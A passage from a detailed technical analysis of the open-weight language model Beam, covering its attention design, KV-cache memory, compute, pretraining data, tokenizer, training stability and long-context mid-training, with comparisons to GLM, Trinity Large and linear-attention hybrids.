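where p is the token's position and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The factor stays at 1 for the first 8,191 tokens and reaches about 1.48 at a million. In the example, the highest score rises from 11.3 to 16.8 and the relevant token's weight goes back up to 95%.

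Raschka lists query scaling together with NoPE in Beam's global layers, so he most likely means a rule of this kind. His entry doesn't include the formula, and Reflection may have chosen different constants or a learned multiplier. Anyone running Beam needs the exact rule, because without it the model would behave differently from the one Reflection trained, especially on long texts.

Scaling helps only when the right token already has the highest score. In a code base full of similar functions, for example, a few hundred distractors might score almost as high, and a larger factor would then increase the contrast only slightly.

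### How much memory the KV cache takes

The figure of 208 KiB per token is correct only for the first 512 tokens. After that, each local layer discards the oldest token's keys and values whenever it adds new ones, so its cache stops growing. The 43 local windows together take up

43 × 512 × 4 KiB = 86 MiB,

which is less than 0.1 GiB. Only the nine global layers continue to grow, by 9 × 4 = 36 KiB for every token.

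At Beam's full context length of 1,048,576 tokens, the global layers need 36 GiB of cache. If all 52 layers were global, the cache would take 208 GiB. A context of 100,000 tokens, which a long coding session can easily reach, needs about 3.5 GiB, and one of 10,000 tokens needs 0.43 GiB.

The 33-billion-parameter coding model mentioned earlier has the same per-token cache figure as Beam, but all of its layers are global. At its maximum context of 524,288 tokens, its cache takes up 104 GiB, while Beam's takes up 18 GiB at the same length. A single per-token figure is therefore a poor guide to memory use in long contexts. Raschka rates Beam's cache "High" and GLM-5.4's, at 93 KiB per token, "Moderate", but Beam's is smaller in any context longer than about 1,500 tokens.

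Even 36 GiB is a lot of memory for one user's context. Beam's weights take up about 501 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and the keys and values for 13 full-length contexts would take up about the same amount. A provider that serves hundreds of people from one copy of the model can hold full-length contexts for only a few of them at a time. Storing keys and values at one byte per number instead of two would halve the memory each context needs, but lose some precision.

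### How the work grows with the context

For each earlier token, a head multiplies the query by a key and then multiplies a value by its weight. With vectors of length d, each step takes about 2d FLOP, so the head needs 4d in all. For 48 heads of 128 numbers, this comes to 24,576 FLOP per earlier token in each layer. In a context of n tokens, with n greater than 512, the attention work for one new token is

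24,576 × (9n + 43 × 512).

The first term grows linearly, while the second is constant at about 0.5 billion FLOP. Using Beam's active parameters takes about another 47 billion FLOP per token, regardless of context length.

| Context | Attention work per new token | Compared with the active parameters | If all 52 layers were global |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 2.8 billion FLOP | 6% | 27% |
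| 100,000 tokens | 23 billion FLOP | 48% | 2.7 times |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 222 billion FLOP | 4.7 times | 27 times |

If Beam has 48 heads, as estimated, attention starts to use more compute than the parameters at a context of about 209,000 tokens. With 64 heads this would happen at about 156,000 tokens, and with 32 at about 315,000. For any of these head counts, the usual estimate of 2 FLOP per active parameter works well for short contexts but leaves out 77% to 87% of the compute at the maximum context length.

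Raschka points out in *hybrid attention* that when a model reads a prompt, the work of comparing positions grows with the square of the prompt's length, because every token must be compared with those before it. The average token has half the prompt before it, so for a million-token prompt, Beam's attention takes about 2.4 times as much computation as applying its parameters. Together, the two take about 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP before the model writes its first word.

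When the model generates text, moving data usually takes longer than the arithmetic. To produce each token, the hardware has to read the whole cache of every global layer. With a million tokens of context, these caches total around 37 gigabytes, more than the 23 gigabytes of active parameters at one byte each. Batching widens the gap because many users can share one read of the weights, but each user has a separate cache.

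Grouped-query attention helps here too. Once a GPU has loaded a key, it can compare that key with six queries instead of one, which gives about 6 FLOP per byte read. Modern GPUs can do hundreds of operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so they still spend most of this step waiting for memory.

### Compressed and sparse attention in GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that Reflection compares Beam with, reduces these requirements in other ways. Raschka lists it under compressed attention, sparse attention and the reuse of token selections between layers.

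The compressed part is multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Each layer stores one compressed vector per token and derives the keys and values of all heads from it. In DeepSeek's models this vector has 512 numbers, plus 64 that carry the position, so a layer needs 1.125 KiB per token, compared with 4 KiB for a layer in Beam. But the efficient way to run it is to compare queries directly with the compressed vectors, which are longer than ordinary keys, so each head does about four times as much arithmetic per earlier token.

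Sparse attention removes most of that work. A small component, the indexer, gives every earlier token a rough score, and the layer then applies full attention only to the highest-scoring tokens, typically 2,048 of them. The indexer still scans the whole context, so its work grows with context length. Raschka explains in *Blog and Notes* that GLM-5.2 introduced IndexShare, which reuses one selection in several layers so that fewer of them need to run an indexer.

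Sparse attention doesn't save memory, because the model must keep every token's cache entry in case that token is selected later, and it even adds a little. Naive-N0.5-Flash is a version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 with sparse attention in its nine global layers, and the change raised its cache from 217.5 to 219.75 KiB per token. Nine indexers would need the extra 2.25 KiB if each stored 128 numbers per token.

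Beam also has nine global layers, and making the same change to sparse attention would raise the growing part of its cache from 36 to 38.25 KiB per token. With a 16-head indexer like the one in Naive-N0.5-Flash, the attention work at a million tokens would fall from 222 billion FLOP to about 38 billion. The hardware would read a little over 2 GiB of cache for each new token instead of about 34. At 10,000 tokens, the change would make little difference.

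GLM has a larger cache than Beam because all its layers keep the whole context. For GLM-5.4, a later model in the same family, Raschka estimates a cache of 93 KiB per token from the dimensions of GLM-5. If GLM-5.2 has similar dimensions, its cache for a full context is about 93 GiB, around 2.6 times the size of Beam's. GLM-5.2 would still read less from its cache per token than Beam does, probably 5 or 6 GiB, nearly all for the indexers.

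The main risk of sparse attention is that the indexer fails to select a token that matters. The layer then can't use that token at all, and neither can any other layer that shares the selection. Beam's global layers give every token at least some weight. When DeepSeek added sparse attention to an existing model in 2025, its scores on standard benchmarks rose or fell only slightly. This is reasonably good evidence that sparse attention does little harm, since the two models were otherwise closely matched, but few of those benchmarks involve contexts anywhere near a million tokens.

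### Linear-attention hybrids

Another group of models replaces most attention layers with linear attention, which has no growing cache. In its simplest form, each head keeps a fixed-size matrix S, adds v(i) · k(i)ᵀ to it for each token, and multiplies it by the query to read from it. Newer versions, such as Gated DeltaNet and Moonshot AI's Kimi Delta Attention, also let old content fade and correct what S already holds for a key before writing a new value.

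A matrix for keys of 128 numbers can hold at most 128 associations without interference, because no more than 128 vectors of that many numbers can all be at right angles to one another. The hybrids therefore keep some full-attention layers, which, as Raschka explains, give the model regular access to individual tokens.

Beam's local layers do a similar job to linear attention layers, but each stores the last 512 tokens exactly and nothing older, whereas a linear layer keeps an approximate record of all earlier tokens. A linear layer with 64 heads and a 128-by-128 matrix for each head would take up 2 MiB at two bytes per number, the same as one of Beam's local windows.

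The closest comparison to Beam is Ling 3.1 Flash, a hybrid with 560 billion parameters, 25 billion of them active. Like Beam, it has nine layers that keep the whole context, but these use compressed attention, and the other 63 use linear attention.

| Model | Layers that keep the whole context | Other layers | Growth per token | Cache at 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 9 of 52, grouped-query | Local | 36 KiB | 36 GiB |
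| Muse Spark Open | 16 of 62, grouped-query | Local | 64 KiB | 64 GiB |
| GLM-5.4 | 78 of 78, compressed and sparse | None | 93 KiB | 93 GiB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 of 93, compressed and sparse | Linear | 33 KiB | 33 GiB |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | 9 of 72, compressed | Linear | 10.1 KiB | 10.1 GiB |

The figures come from Raschka, with the local layers subtracted for Beam and Muse Spark Open. They exclude local windows and the fixed-size matrices of linear layers, which add little memory at this context length. The whole difference between Beam and Ling 3.1 Flash comes from compression in the nine full-context layers, so Reflection could have achieved most of the saving without linear attention.

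There is less evidence on quality. Lynskey, in *Linear-Attention Hybrids*, describes the trade as a small loss of accuracy for a roughly tenfold cut in long-context cost. Bae, Acun and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, write that mixtures of attention and Mamba, a related kind of fixed-memory layer, can balance quality and efficiency well, especially in long contexts. They also note that developers have shared few systematic comparisons, which makes it hard to tell whether a hybrid's good scores come from its attention design or from better data.

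MiniMax's repeated changes of attention design show how unsettled the question is. Its M1 model was a linear hybrid. M2 returned to full attention, and MiniMax's engineers said that the hybrids they tried had looked fine on standard benchmarks but were weaker at multi-step reasoning. M3 switched to sparse attention, and M3.1-Flash uses it in all 60 layers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro keeps the 69 linear layers of Kimi K3 and makes the other 24 sparse, which raised the cache from 27 to 33 KiB per token.

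Beam's local windows are a more cautious choice. They don't require training an indexer or adding a new kind of memory, and standard software already runs them well. Reflection had only a few months for all of Beam's training, so these advantages may have mattered more than a smaller cache.

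## Pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens

Pretraining produced Beam Base, the next-token predictor that Reflection later turned into Beam. Reflection has published the amount of text, the number of GPUs and the approximate length of the run, but has said much less about the text itself.

### What the text contained

Deutscher reports that the text came from the public web and commercial sources and included a significant amount of software code. Reflection presumably licensed or bought the commercial text. It doesn't appear to have disclosed the sellers, the share of code, the mix of human languages, the amount of synthetic text (text written by other models) or the date at which collection stopped. According to Particle News, in 2025 Laskin stressed data provenance as a way to win the trust of companies and governments, but Reflection planned to keep its datasets private, so customers have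 to rely on its account of where the text came from.

The training schedule puts a rough limit on the data's cut-off date. Reflection previewed the model on 5 October 2026, after just under four weeks of pretraining and four weeks of reinforcement learning. Unless the stages overlapped, pretraining began by about mid-August. The web text probably dates from some months earlier because filtering takes time, but mid-training could have added newer material.

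Beam processed 23.8 trillion tokens in pretraining, but the collection may contain fewer distinct tokens, because developers often repeat their best sources. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes over the same text helped almost as much as new text.

### How developers curate text

A Chinese-language lecture outline by ttylerzh on training a model like DeepSeek-V3 lists the usual steps: removing duplicates, classifying documents by quality, choosing the mixture and adding synthetic text. Reflection probably did something similar, but the details below come from other models.

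Exact copies are easy to find. Near-copies, such as a news story on fifty sites with fifty different menus, are harder. A common method cuts each document into short overlapping phrases and measures

J = phrases in both documents / phrases in either document.

Two documents with 100 phrases each and 90 in common have J = 90/110, or 0.82. Comparing billions of documents pair by pair would take too much computation, so the software uses MinHash. It turns each phrase into a pseudo-random number and keeps the smallest number for each document. Two documents get the same smallest number with probability J. Repeating this with many numberings gives each document a short signature, and the software compares only documents whose signatures partly match.

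To filter for quality, developers usually train a small classifier on examples of good and bad pages and drop pages that score below a threshold. This can remove a lot of useful text if the good examples are all of one kind. For example, a classifier trained with encyclopedia articles as its good examples may reject a forum thread that contains the only published fix for a bug.

Code needs different rules, and Deutscher reports that Reflection wrote custom filters for each programming language. A line of 2,000 characters is a bad sign in Python, where it often means a program generated the file, but it's normal in some data formats. The developers of StarCoder, an open coding model from 2023, kept an HTML file only if at least 20% of it was visible text, a rule that would make no sense for C or Python.

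The best-documented comparison for Beam is Arcee's American model, Trinity Large. Neurohive's *Trinity-Large-Thinking 400B* reports that more than 8 trillion of its 17 trillion training tokens were synthetic, including 6.5 trillion of web text, about 1 trillion of multilingual text and about 0.8 trillion of code. Models produced this text by rephrasing existing material. For example, a model might rewrite a rambling blog post about database indexes as a short explanation followed by questions and answers. This gives the model in training roughly the same facts in a denser and more varied form. VentureBeat reports a larger corpus of 20 trillion tokens, built with help from the data company DatologyAI, so Arcee may have prepared more text than it used.

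About half of Trinity Large's text was therefore synthetic, which is the main reason Reflection's silence about synthetic data matters. A model that rephrases training text can pass on its errors, and a buyer who cares about where the data came from would want to know which model was used.

### The tokenizer

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The method starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text, and adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new unit. It then repeats the process, in Beam's case perhaps 150,000 times. A frequent word such as "import" ends up as one token, while a rare surname takes several. The vocabulary can encode any text because it still includes all 256 byte values.

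A larger vocabulary encodes the same text in fewer tokens but makes the embedding tables bigger. Beam's vocabulary of 151,936 entries is in the middle of the current range. Raschka lists 128,256 for Marin's model and 202,048 for Muse Spark Open.

Many models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family also have a vocabulary size of 151,936. The description of a Qwen3-VL-32B derivative hosted by FriendliAI gives this figure and attributes it to Qwen's unmodified tokenizer. Alibaba's first Qwen tokenizer, from 2023, had 151,643 ordinary tokens and 208 special ones, for a total of 151,851. Rounding that total up to a multiple of 128, which suits GPUs, gives 151,936. Another company could arrive at the same number independently, but it would need some reason to choose a vocabulary of almost exactly that size.

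Reflection therefore probably reused Qwen's tokenizer, although it doesn't seem to have confirmed this. Comparing the tokenizer file in Beam's download with Qwen's would show whether it did. If so, Reflection used an older version, since Raschka lists 248,320 entries for a model based on Qwen3.8.

None of this is evidence of where Beam's weights came from. The tokenizer is a fixed table that exists before training starts, and developers often reuse another model's to save work. For example, Raschka's catalogue includes a 30-billion-parameter research model that combines Qwen3's layer design with DeepSeek V4's tokenizer.

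The figure of 23.8 trillion depends partly on the tokenizer. The same text can produce noticeably more tokens with one tokenizer than with another, particularly if it contains a lot of code or isn't in English, so comparisons of token counts between models are approximate.

### How much compute pretraining took

Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes 2 FLOP per active parameter. The software then works backwards through the layers to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. For every matrix multiplication in the forward pass, this needs two more: one to calculate the change to the matrix, and one to carry the error back to the layer before. That makes 6 FLOP per active parameter and token, so

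6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers. If Reflection used sequences of 8,192 tokens, a common length for this stage, and Beam has 48 query heads, these comparisons would add only about 3%.

| | Beam | Trinity Large | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 23.4 billion | 13 billion | 37 billion |
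| Total parameters | 501.3 billion | 400 billion | 671 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 23.8 trillion | 17 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Pretraining compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Tokens per active parameter | 1,017 | 1,308 | 400 |
| Tokens per total parameter | 47 | 43 | 22 |

Beam's pretraining took about as much compute as that of DeepSeek V3, a leading open model released in December 2024, almost two years before Beam. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about six times as much.

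According to *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of Reflection's announcement, the company pretrained Beam on 6,144 GPUs in GB300 NVL72 systems, each of which links 72 GPUs. Four weeks on these GPUs would be 4.1 million GPU-hours. The run took slightly less than four weeks, so each GPU did at least 225 trillion useful FLOP per second on average.

That is about 9% of the chip's peak of roughly 2,500 trillion in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. If the run took three weeks, the figure would be 12%. DeepSeek got about 340 trillion from each of its H800 GPUs, an older chip with less than half the peak speed. Some of the gap is normal for a model with many small experts. Reflection was also in a hurry, and tuning software for new hardware takes months, so accepting a low rate may have been cheaper than waiting.

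At an assumed price of $5 per GPU-hour, the whole pretraining run would have cost at most $21 million. That is about a seventh of the $150 million a month that Reflection pays under its contract from July 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). The estimate leaves out the earlier experiments. Deutscher writes that Reflection began with a fairly small prototype and then trained a series of larger models. Developers can find mistakes this way with little compute. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens needs less than one twenty-thousandth of the compute of Beam's final run. The lecture outline by ttylerzh also includes a one-billion-parameter trial, and warns that changing a decision once the main run has started can cost millions of dollars.

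### Why train a small active model on so much text

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to study how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and tokens. They concluded that the two should grow together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Beam was pretrained on about 1,020 tokens per active parameter, or about 47 per total parameter.

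Neither ratio is strictly comparable with the 2022 optimum, which was derived from dense models. A rough convention treats a mixture-of-experts model as equivalent to a dense model whose size is the geometric mean of the active and total parameter counts. For Beam this is √(23.4 × 501.3), or about 108 billion parameters, which gives a ratio of 220 tokens per parameter. All three ratios are well above the 2022 optimum.

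But that optimum minimises only training compute. If Reflection had followed it with the same compute and a dense model, using 20 tokens per parameter, then 6 × N × 20N would equal 3.3 × 10^24, which gives N ≈ 167 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. That model would use 334 billion FLOP to generate each token, seven times Beam's 47 billion.

How much better would it be? Epoch AI refitted the DeepMind team's data in 2024 and got this formula for the prediction error of a dense model with N parameters and D training tokens:

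L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.3478 + 2085/D^0.3658.

For the 167-billion-parameter model, the formula gives a loss of 1.93. For a dense model with only Beam's 23.4 billion active parameters, trained on all 23.8 trillion tokens, it gives 1.96. The smaller model is only slightly worse and takes a seventh of the compute to run. Beam itself should do better than 1.96, because the formula doesn't account for its other 478 billion parameters. But the calculation extrapolates far beyond the models used to fit the formula, so it supports the direction of the argument more than the exact numbers.

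Extra text eventually stops helping much. Doubling Beam's data to 47.6 trillion tokens would lower the predicted error by only 0.006 and double the compute needed for pretraining.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much people use the model. Generating a token takes a third of the compute of training on one, so Beam would have to process about 71 trillion tokens for its users before serving it took as much compute as pretraining. An early version of Trinity Large handled 3.37 trillion tokens in its first two months on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, according to Neurohive. At that rate, Beam would take three and a half years to reach 71 trillion. But OpenRouter carries only part of the traffic to an open model, and Antonoglou told Marshall that models of Beam's size generate the most tokens there. Reflection itself also used the model to generate more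 than 100 million rollouts during reinforcement learning, and each took less compute because Beam has few active parameters.

### Normalisation and residual scaling

A network as deep as Beam can fail during training because the numbers inside it grow too large. The usual symptom is a loss spike, a sudden jump in prediction error from which the model may not recover. Beam's design limits the size of these numbers by normalising the queries and keys in attention and by three other measures that apply to the whole model.

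The first is RMS normalisation, the operation used in QK-Norm:

RMSNorm(x)_i = g_i · x_i / √(mean(x²) + ε).

Here g_i is a learned multiplier for each entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the multipliers are all 1, normalization keeps the vector's direction but discards its overall size. For example, (3, 4, 0, 0) has a root mean square of 2.5 and becomes (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0), and (300, 400, 0, 0) becomes the same vector.

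Many transformers normalise only the vector that goes into each attention or feed-forward step, so the result can still be any size. If one step produces a very large result, it swamps everything that earlier layers contributed to the running vector. Beam's sandwich arrangement normalises the result as well:

x ← x + RMSNorm_out(F(RMSNorm_in(x))),

where F is the attention or feed-forward step. Ming Ding and colleagues at Tsinghua University introduced the sandwich in 2021 for CogView, an image generator whose internal values kept overflowing the 16-bit numbers that stored them.

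This fixes the size of each update, but Beam makes 104 of them, two in each of its 52 layers. Depth scaling keeps the total under control. If Beam follows Trinity Large's rule, each update starts with a root mean square of 1/√52. Early in training the updates point in more or less unrelated directions, so their squares add up:

104 × (1/52) = 2.

The sum of all the updates then has a root mean square of √2, or about 1.4. Without depth scaling it would be √104, or about 10, and an embedding that started at size 1 would be a small part of the final vector. The rule sets only the initial values of the multipliers, which training can change. Reflection may have used a different version of the rule.

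Arcee adopted the combination for stability, and Huawei researchers found direct evidence for this benefit in 2025. They compared depth-scaled sandwich normalisation with the ordinary kind, and the depth-scaled version removed the loss spikes in Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 94 layers. Beam has fewer layers, so it may have needed this protection less.

### The cap on the output scores

The last measure applies after the final layer, where the model gives each of the 151,936 vocabulary entries a score z. The softmax that follows depends only on the differences between these scores, so adding 1,000 to every score would not change the prediction. The ordinary training objective therefore does little to stop the scores from drifting upwards together. Large scores lose precision in the BF16 number format, which can represent only every fourth whole number between 512 and 1,024, so a difference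 of 1 between two tokens' scores would often vanish.

Beam replaces each score with

30 · tanh(z/30).

A score of 10 becomes about 9.6, a score of 60 becomes about 28.9, and all capped scores stay between −30 and 30. The cap also weakens the training signal for extreme scores. At z = 60, the slope of the curve is 0.07, so the gradient passed back is 7% of what it would be without the cap. Google used the same formula with the same constant in Gemma 2 in 2024.

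The model can still be very confident. If one token scores 30 and all the others score 0, the chance of picking any of the others is about one in 70 million. The cap preserves the order of the candidates but changes their probabilities. Two tokens with raw scores of 30 and 25 come out at 22.9 and 20.5, so the first goes from being 148 times as likely as the second to about 11 times. Software that runs Beam without the cap would therefore choose too predictably when sampling.

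### Optimizer and number format

Reflection does not appear to have named its optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. AdamW, the default for many years, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and uses the second to adjust the size of each step. Arcee trained the Trinity models mainly with Muon, which keeps one average and reshapes the update to each weight matrix as a whole so that no single direction dominates. Muon is now common enough that Reflection could well have used it, but the released weights are unlikely to show whether it did.

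The number format used in training is also unclear. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications in 8-bit numbers, which are faster than BF16 but overflow more easily, and GB300 chips support both. Deutscher mentions that Reflection released Beam in several lower-precision versions, but Reflection may have converted these after training, so they don't show which format it used in training.

### Two months of training and what went wrong in them

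Deutscher also writes that Reflection trained Beam over two months on several thousand GPUs. Pretraining took under four weeks, so this figure must include later training. Pretraining and the later four-week run on 10,500 GPUs took just under eight weeks together, and the two months may be a rounded total for these two runs. If the figure also includes mid-training, that stage would have taken about a week, since two months is nearly nine weeks.

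Hardware failures are routine in training runs that use thousands of GPUs. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, or about one per 2,100 GPU-days. At that rate, Reflection would have had about 80 during pretraining. Reflection's failure rate seems to have been lower. Deutscher reports 71 errors with a median recovery time of eight minutes, apparently for the reinforcement learning run. That is one per 4,100 GPU-days, which would mean about 40 failures in pretraining, or one every 16 hours.

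A failure usually stops the whole run, because every GPU has to wait for results from the others. To resume after a failure, the run needs a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters, the optimizer's running averages and the position in the data. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory, treats checkpoints and automatic restarts as ways to make the most of each GPU-hour. A checkpoint for a model of Beam's size would take up about 6 terabytes with AdamW and four bytes for each stored number.

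Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. An old approximation by John Young gives the best interval as

T = √(2 · δ · M),

where δ is the time that each save holds up training and M is the average time between failures. With a failure every 16 hours and a delay of one minute per save, the best interval is about 44 minutes, and saving and repeated work together cost about 4.6% of the run. If the GPUs carry on while the data goes to disk and the delay falls to five seconds, the best interval is 13 minutes and the cost drops to 1.3%.

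Bad data causes another kind of fault, in which the hardware keeps running but the model gets worse. A damaged file or thousands of lines of repeated characters can push the parameters in a harmful direction, and restarting from the latest checkpoint doesn't help if that checkpoint was saved after the damage. Google's engineers saw about 20 loss spikes while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, in 2022. They went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches, and the spikes did not return. When they fed the same batches to the model from a different checkpoint, the loss didn't spike, so the cause was a combination of the data and the state of the model.

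Reflection automated a similar procedure, and Park says its team includes people who worked on PaLM. Deutscher says the system detects certain data-quality errors, returns the run to an earlier state and continues from there. It isn't clear how the system recognises these errors, whether it skips the data responsible, or how often Reflection needed it in pretraining as opposed to reinforcement learning.

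The company also says that it had practically no cluster downtime. That is plausible with recovery times of around eight minutes, since 40 such stops would add up to a little over five hours in four weeks, or 0.8% of the time. But downtime doesn't include discarded work. Going back two hours on 6,144 GPUs discards about 12,300 GPU-hours of work, even if every machine stays busy.

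## Mid-training and the one-million-token context

According to Deutscher, mid-training, the stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, improved Beam Base's reasoning and extended its context. The context now reaches one million tokens. Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* compares that length to about ten copies of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. A coding agent could fit a fairly large repository and the record of its work so far in that context.

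### Why long context comes late

Training only on 8,192-token sequences does not teach attention heads to find a line 100,000 tokens back or to ignore everything in between. Rotary position encoding in the global layers also produces the untrained angles described earlier. With the original settings and heads of 128 numbers, the slowest-turning pair of numbers rotates 27 degrees over 4,096 tokens and 180 degrees over 27,000. Shouyuan Chen and colleagues at Meta showed in 2023 that attention scores can become enormous at untrained distances, which ruins the model's predictions.

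Developers could avoid both problems by using long sequences from the start, but that takes more compute. If Beam has 48 query heads, as estimated earlier, attention adds about 3% to its compute per token in sequences of 8,192 tokens and about 250% in sequences of 1,048,576. Pretraining entirely at full length would have taken about 3.4 times as much compute, or roughly three months instead of four weeks on the same GPUs. If all 52 layers used global attention, the factor would have been about 14.

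Memory is a harder limit. The training software has to store each layer's inputs until it works backwards through the network. At a layer width of 5,120 and two bytes per number, the inputs to Beam's 52 layers take up 520 GiB for a single full-length sequence, nearly twice the memory of a GB300 GPU. Developers therefore split long sequences across several GPUs, which then have to exchange keys and values. Beam's local layers make this easier, since each GPU needs only those for the last 511 tokens of the slice before its own, but the GPUs still have to exchange all the keys and values for the nine global layers.

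Long sequences also make each training step less varied. A batch of 67 million tokens can hold 8,192 sequences of 8,192 tokens each, but only 64 sequences of a million tokens each.

Suitable training text is also scarce. Most web pages contain no more than a few thousand tokens, and even *War and Peace*, at roughly 800,000, is shorter than Beam's one-million-token limit. Joining unrelated pages makes a long sequence but teaches the model little about using distant context, because one page doesn't help to predict another. Code repositories are a better source, since a function in one file may depend on a definition in another.

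A model that already predicts text well may need fairly little long text to extend its context. *Scaling Context, Not Parameters* (2025) cites work by Yao Fu and colleagues in which one to two billion tokens were enough. But their target was 128,000 tokens, and their models were much smaller than Beam. A billion tokens would make fewer than 1,000 sequences of Beam's full context length, so Reflection probably used a good deal more.

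Some developers start earlier. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on a fully open model from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes work on long context, reasoning and tool use throughout training.

### What is known about Beam's mid-training

Reflection doesn't appear to have published the length of the stage, the number of tokens, the data mix or the sequence lengths. It is also unclear whether Reflection extended the context in one step or several, and whether it changed the position encoding.

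Even a short stage could have covered a lot of text. At the pretraining rate, 6,144 GPUs can process about 6 trillion tokens a week in short sequences, or 1.8 trillion in full-length sequences if the GPUs work just as efficiently.

Developers commonly work on context and reasoning in the same stage. Microsoft AI (2026) emphasised science, mathematics and code in the mid-training of its MAI-Thinking-1 model, which had a maximum context of 256K tokens after that stage. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power* reports that mid-training works best on a model that can already process long sequences, and that reinforcement learning benefits from mid-training but can't replace it. After mid-training, IBM's Granite-3.3-8B gradually learned during reinforcement learning to solve mathematics and code problems that it could not solve at the start. If Reflection used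 the order that worked best for IBM, it lengthened Beam's context before working on reasoning.

### How GLM-4.5 went from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens

Z.ai documented this kind of stage in its 2025 report on GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-parameter predecessor of GLM-5.2.

| Step | Sequence length | Tokens | Main material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,096 | 22 trillion | General text, then more code and reasoning |
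| Repository code | 32,768 | 500 billion | Whole repositories, issues, pull requests and commits |
| Synthetic reasoning | 32,768 | 500 billion | Worked solutions in mathematics, science and programming |
| Long context and agents | 131,072 | 100 billion | Long documents and synthetic records of agents at work |

For the repository step, Z.ai joined files from the same repository into one sequence so the model could learn how they depend on one another. It did the same with related issues and code changes. A sequence might contain a bug report, the discussion and the fix.

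At this point, Z.ai also raised the base of the rotary encoding from 10,000 to 1,000,000, which slows most of the rotations. In a head that rotates 128 numbers, the slowest pair now takes about 5 million tokens to complete a circle instead of 54,000. Over 131,072 tokens it turns about 9 degrees, well within the 27 degrees it covered before the change. The model was already trained on these angles, but each one now corresponds to a different distance, so the model needs further training to adjust.

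In pretraining, Z.ai let documents break off wherever a sequence ended, but in mid-training it arranged them to fit within sequences because truncated solutions are poor training material.

The three mid-training steps used about 5% of all training tokens, and the longest sequences accounted for 0.4%. At the same 5% share, Beam's mid-training would have used about 1.2 trillion tokens, which the pretraining GPUs could process in less than a week.

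GLM-4.5's context is an eighth as long as Beam's. Alibaba went further with Qwen2.5-1M in January 2025, raising the training sequence length in steps from 4,096 to 262,144 tokens. In the long steps, it kept a quarter of the sequences shorter than the maximum so that the model would stay good at ordinary lengths. Alibaba also added artificial exercises, such as putting shuffled paragraphs back in order, because predicting natural text rarely requires information from far back. Qwen2.5-1M reaches a million tokens without training at that length by regrouping positions when it runs, so that no distance between tokens exceeds the trained range.

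### What Beam's design makes easier

Beam uses rotary position embeddings only in its local layers, so Reflection didn't need to slow the rotations to extend the context to one million tokens. It could therefore focus mid-training on training the nine global layers to find the right token among many more candidates.

Jie Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that models without position encoding could handle longer texts than models with the usual encodings, but still failed when the texts got long enough. The failures coincided with attention spreading over too many tokens, and it helped to adjust how sharply each head focuses. Beam's query scaling applies the same idea.

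Bowen Yang and colleagues at Cohere tested several of the techniques Beam uses in 2025. A model that combined local rotary layers with global layers without position encoding performed better on long texts than a purely rotary one. But they also found QK-Norm, which Beam uses, made a model worse at retrieving facts from long texts, because the model's attention was less concentrated. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the cap on scores left the relevant token with under 8% of the weight at a million tokens. Query scaling should counteract this, but measuring how well would require testing Beam itself.

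Rounding is a less obvious risk. Software usually calculates the rotations in the local layers from each token's absolute position. Above 524,288, the BF16 format can represent only every 4,096th whole number. A program that stored positions in BF16 would therefore give thousands of neighbouring tokens the same position, and the local layers would lose information about word order. Tests on short texts wouldn't reveal this error, but calculating the angles in 32-bit numbers avoids it.

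### Configured, trained and served length

Raschka lists Beam's context as 1,048,576 tokens, or 2^20. This is the configured limit, a setting for the longest text the software will accept. Changing it does not change the model's weights. Someone could set it to four million and the model would probably still run, but its answers might be useless.

The longest sequence in training is better evidence of what a model can handle, and for Beam it is unknown. Mid-training extended the context, so it presumably included long sequences, but they could have been much shorter than a million tokens. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on sequences of up to 256K tokens in 2025 and advertised a context of 10 million. That model also mixes local rotary layers with global layers that have no position encoding. Raschka's catalogue gives two different lengths for several recent models:

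| Model | Larger figure | Smaller figure |
|---|---|---|
| Aleph Alpha's 78-billion-parameter model | 1,048,576, extrapolated | 262,144, native |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash | 1,048,576, in fine-tuning and use | 128K, in pretraining |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | 1 million, reported | 262,144, in the configuration file |
| Domyn Edge | 1,048,576, in training | 262,144, recommended for use |

Aleph Alpha's model has the attention layers most similar to Beam's, but it reaches a million tokens only by extrapolating beyond its training length. Domyn, more cautiously, recommends a context length only a quarter of the one it used in training.

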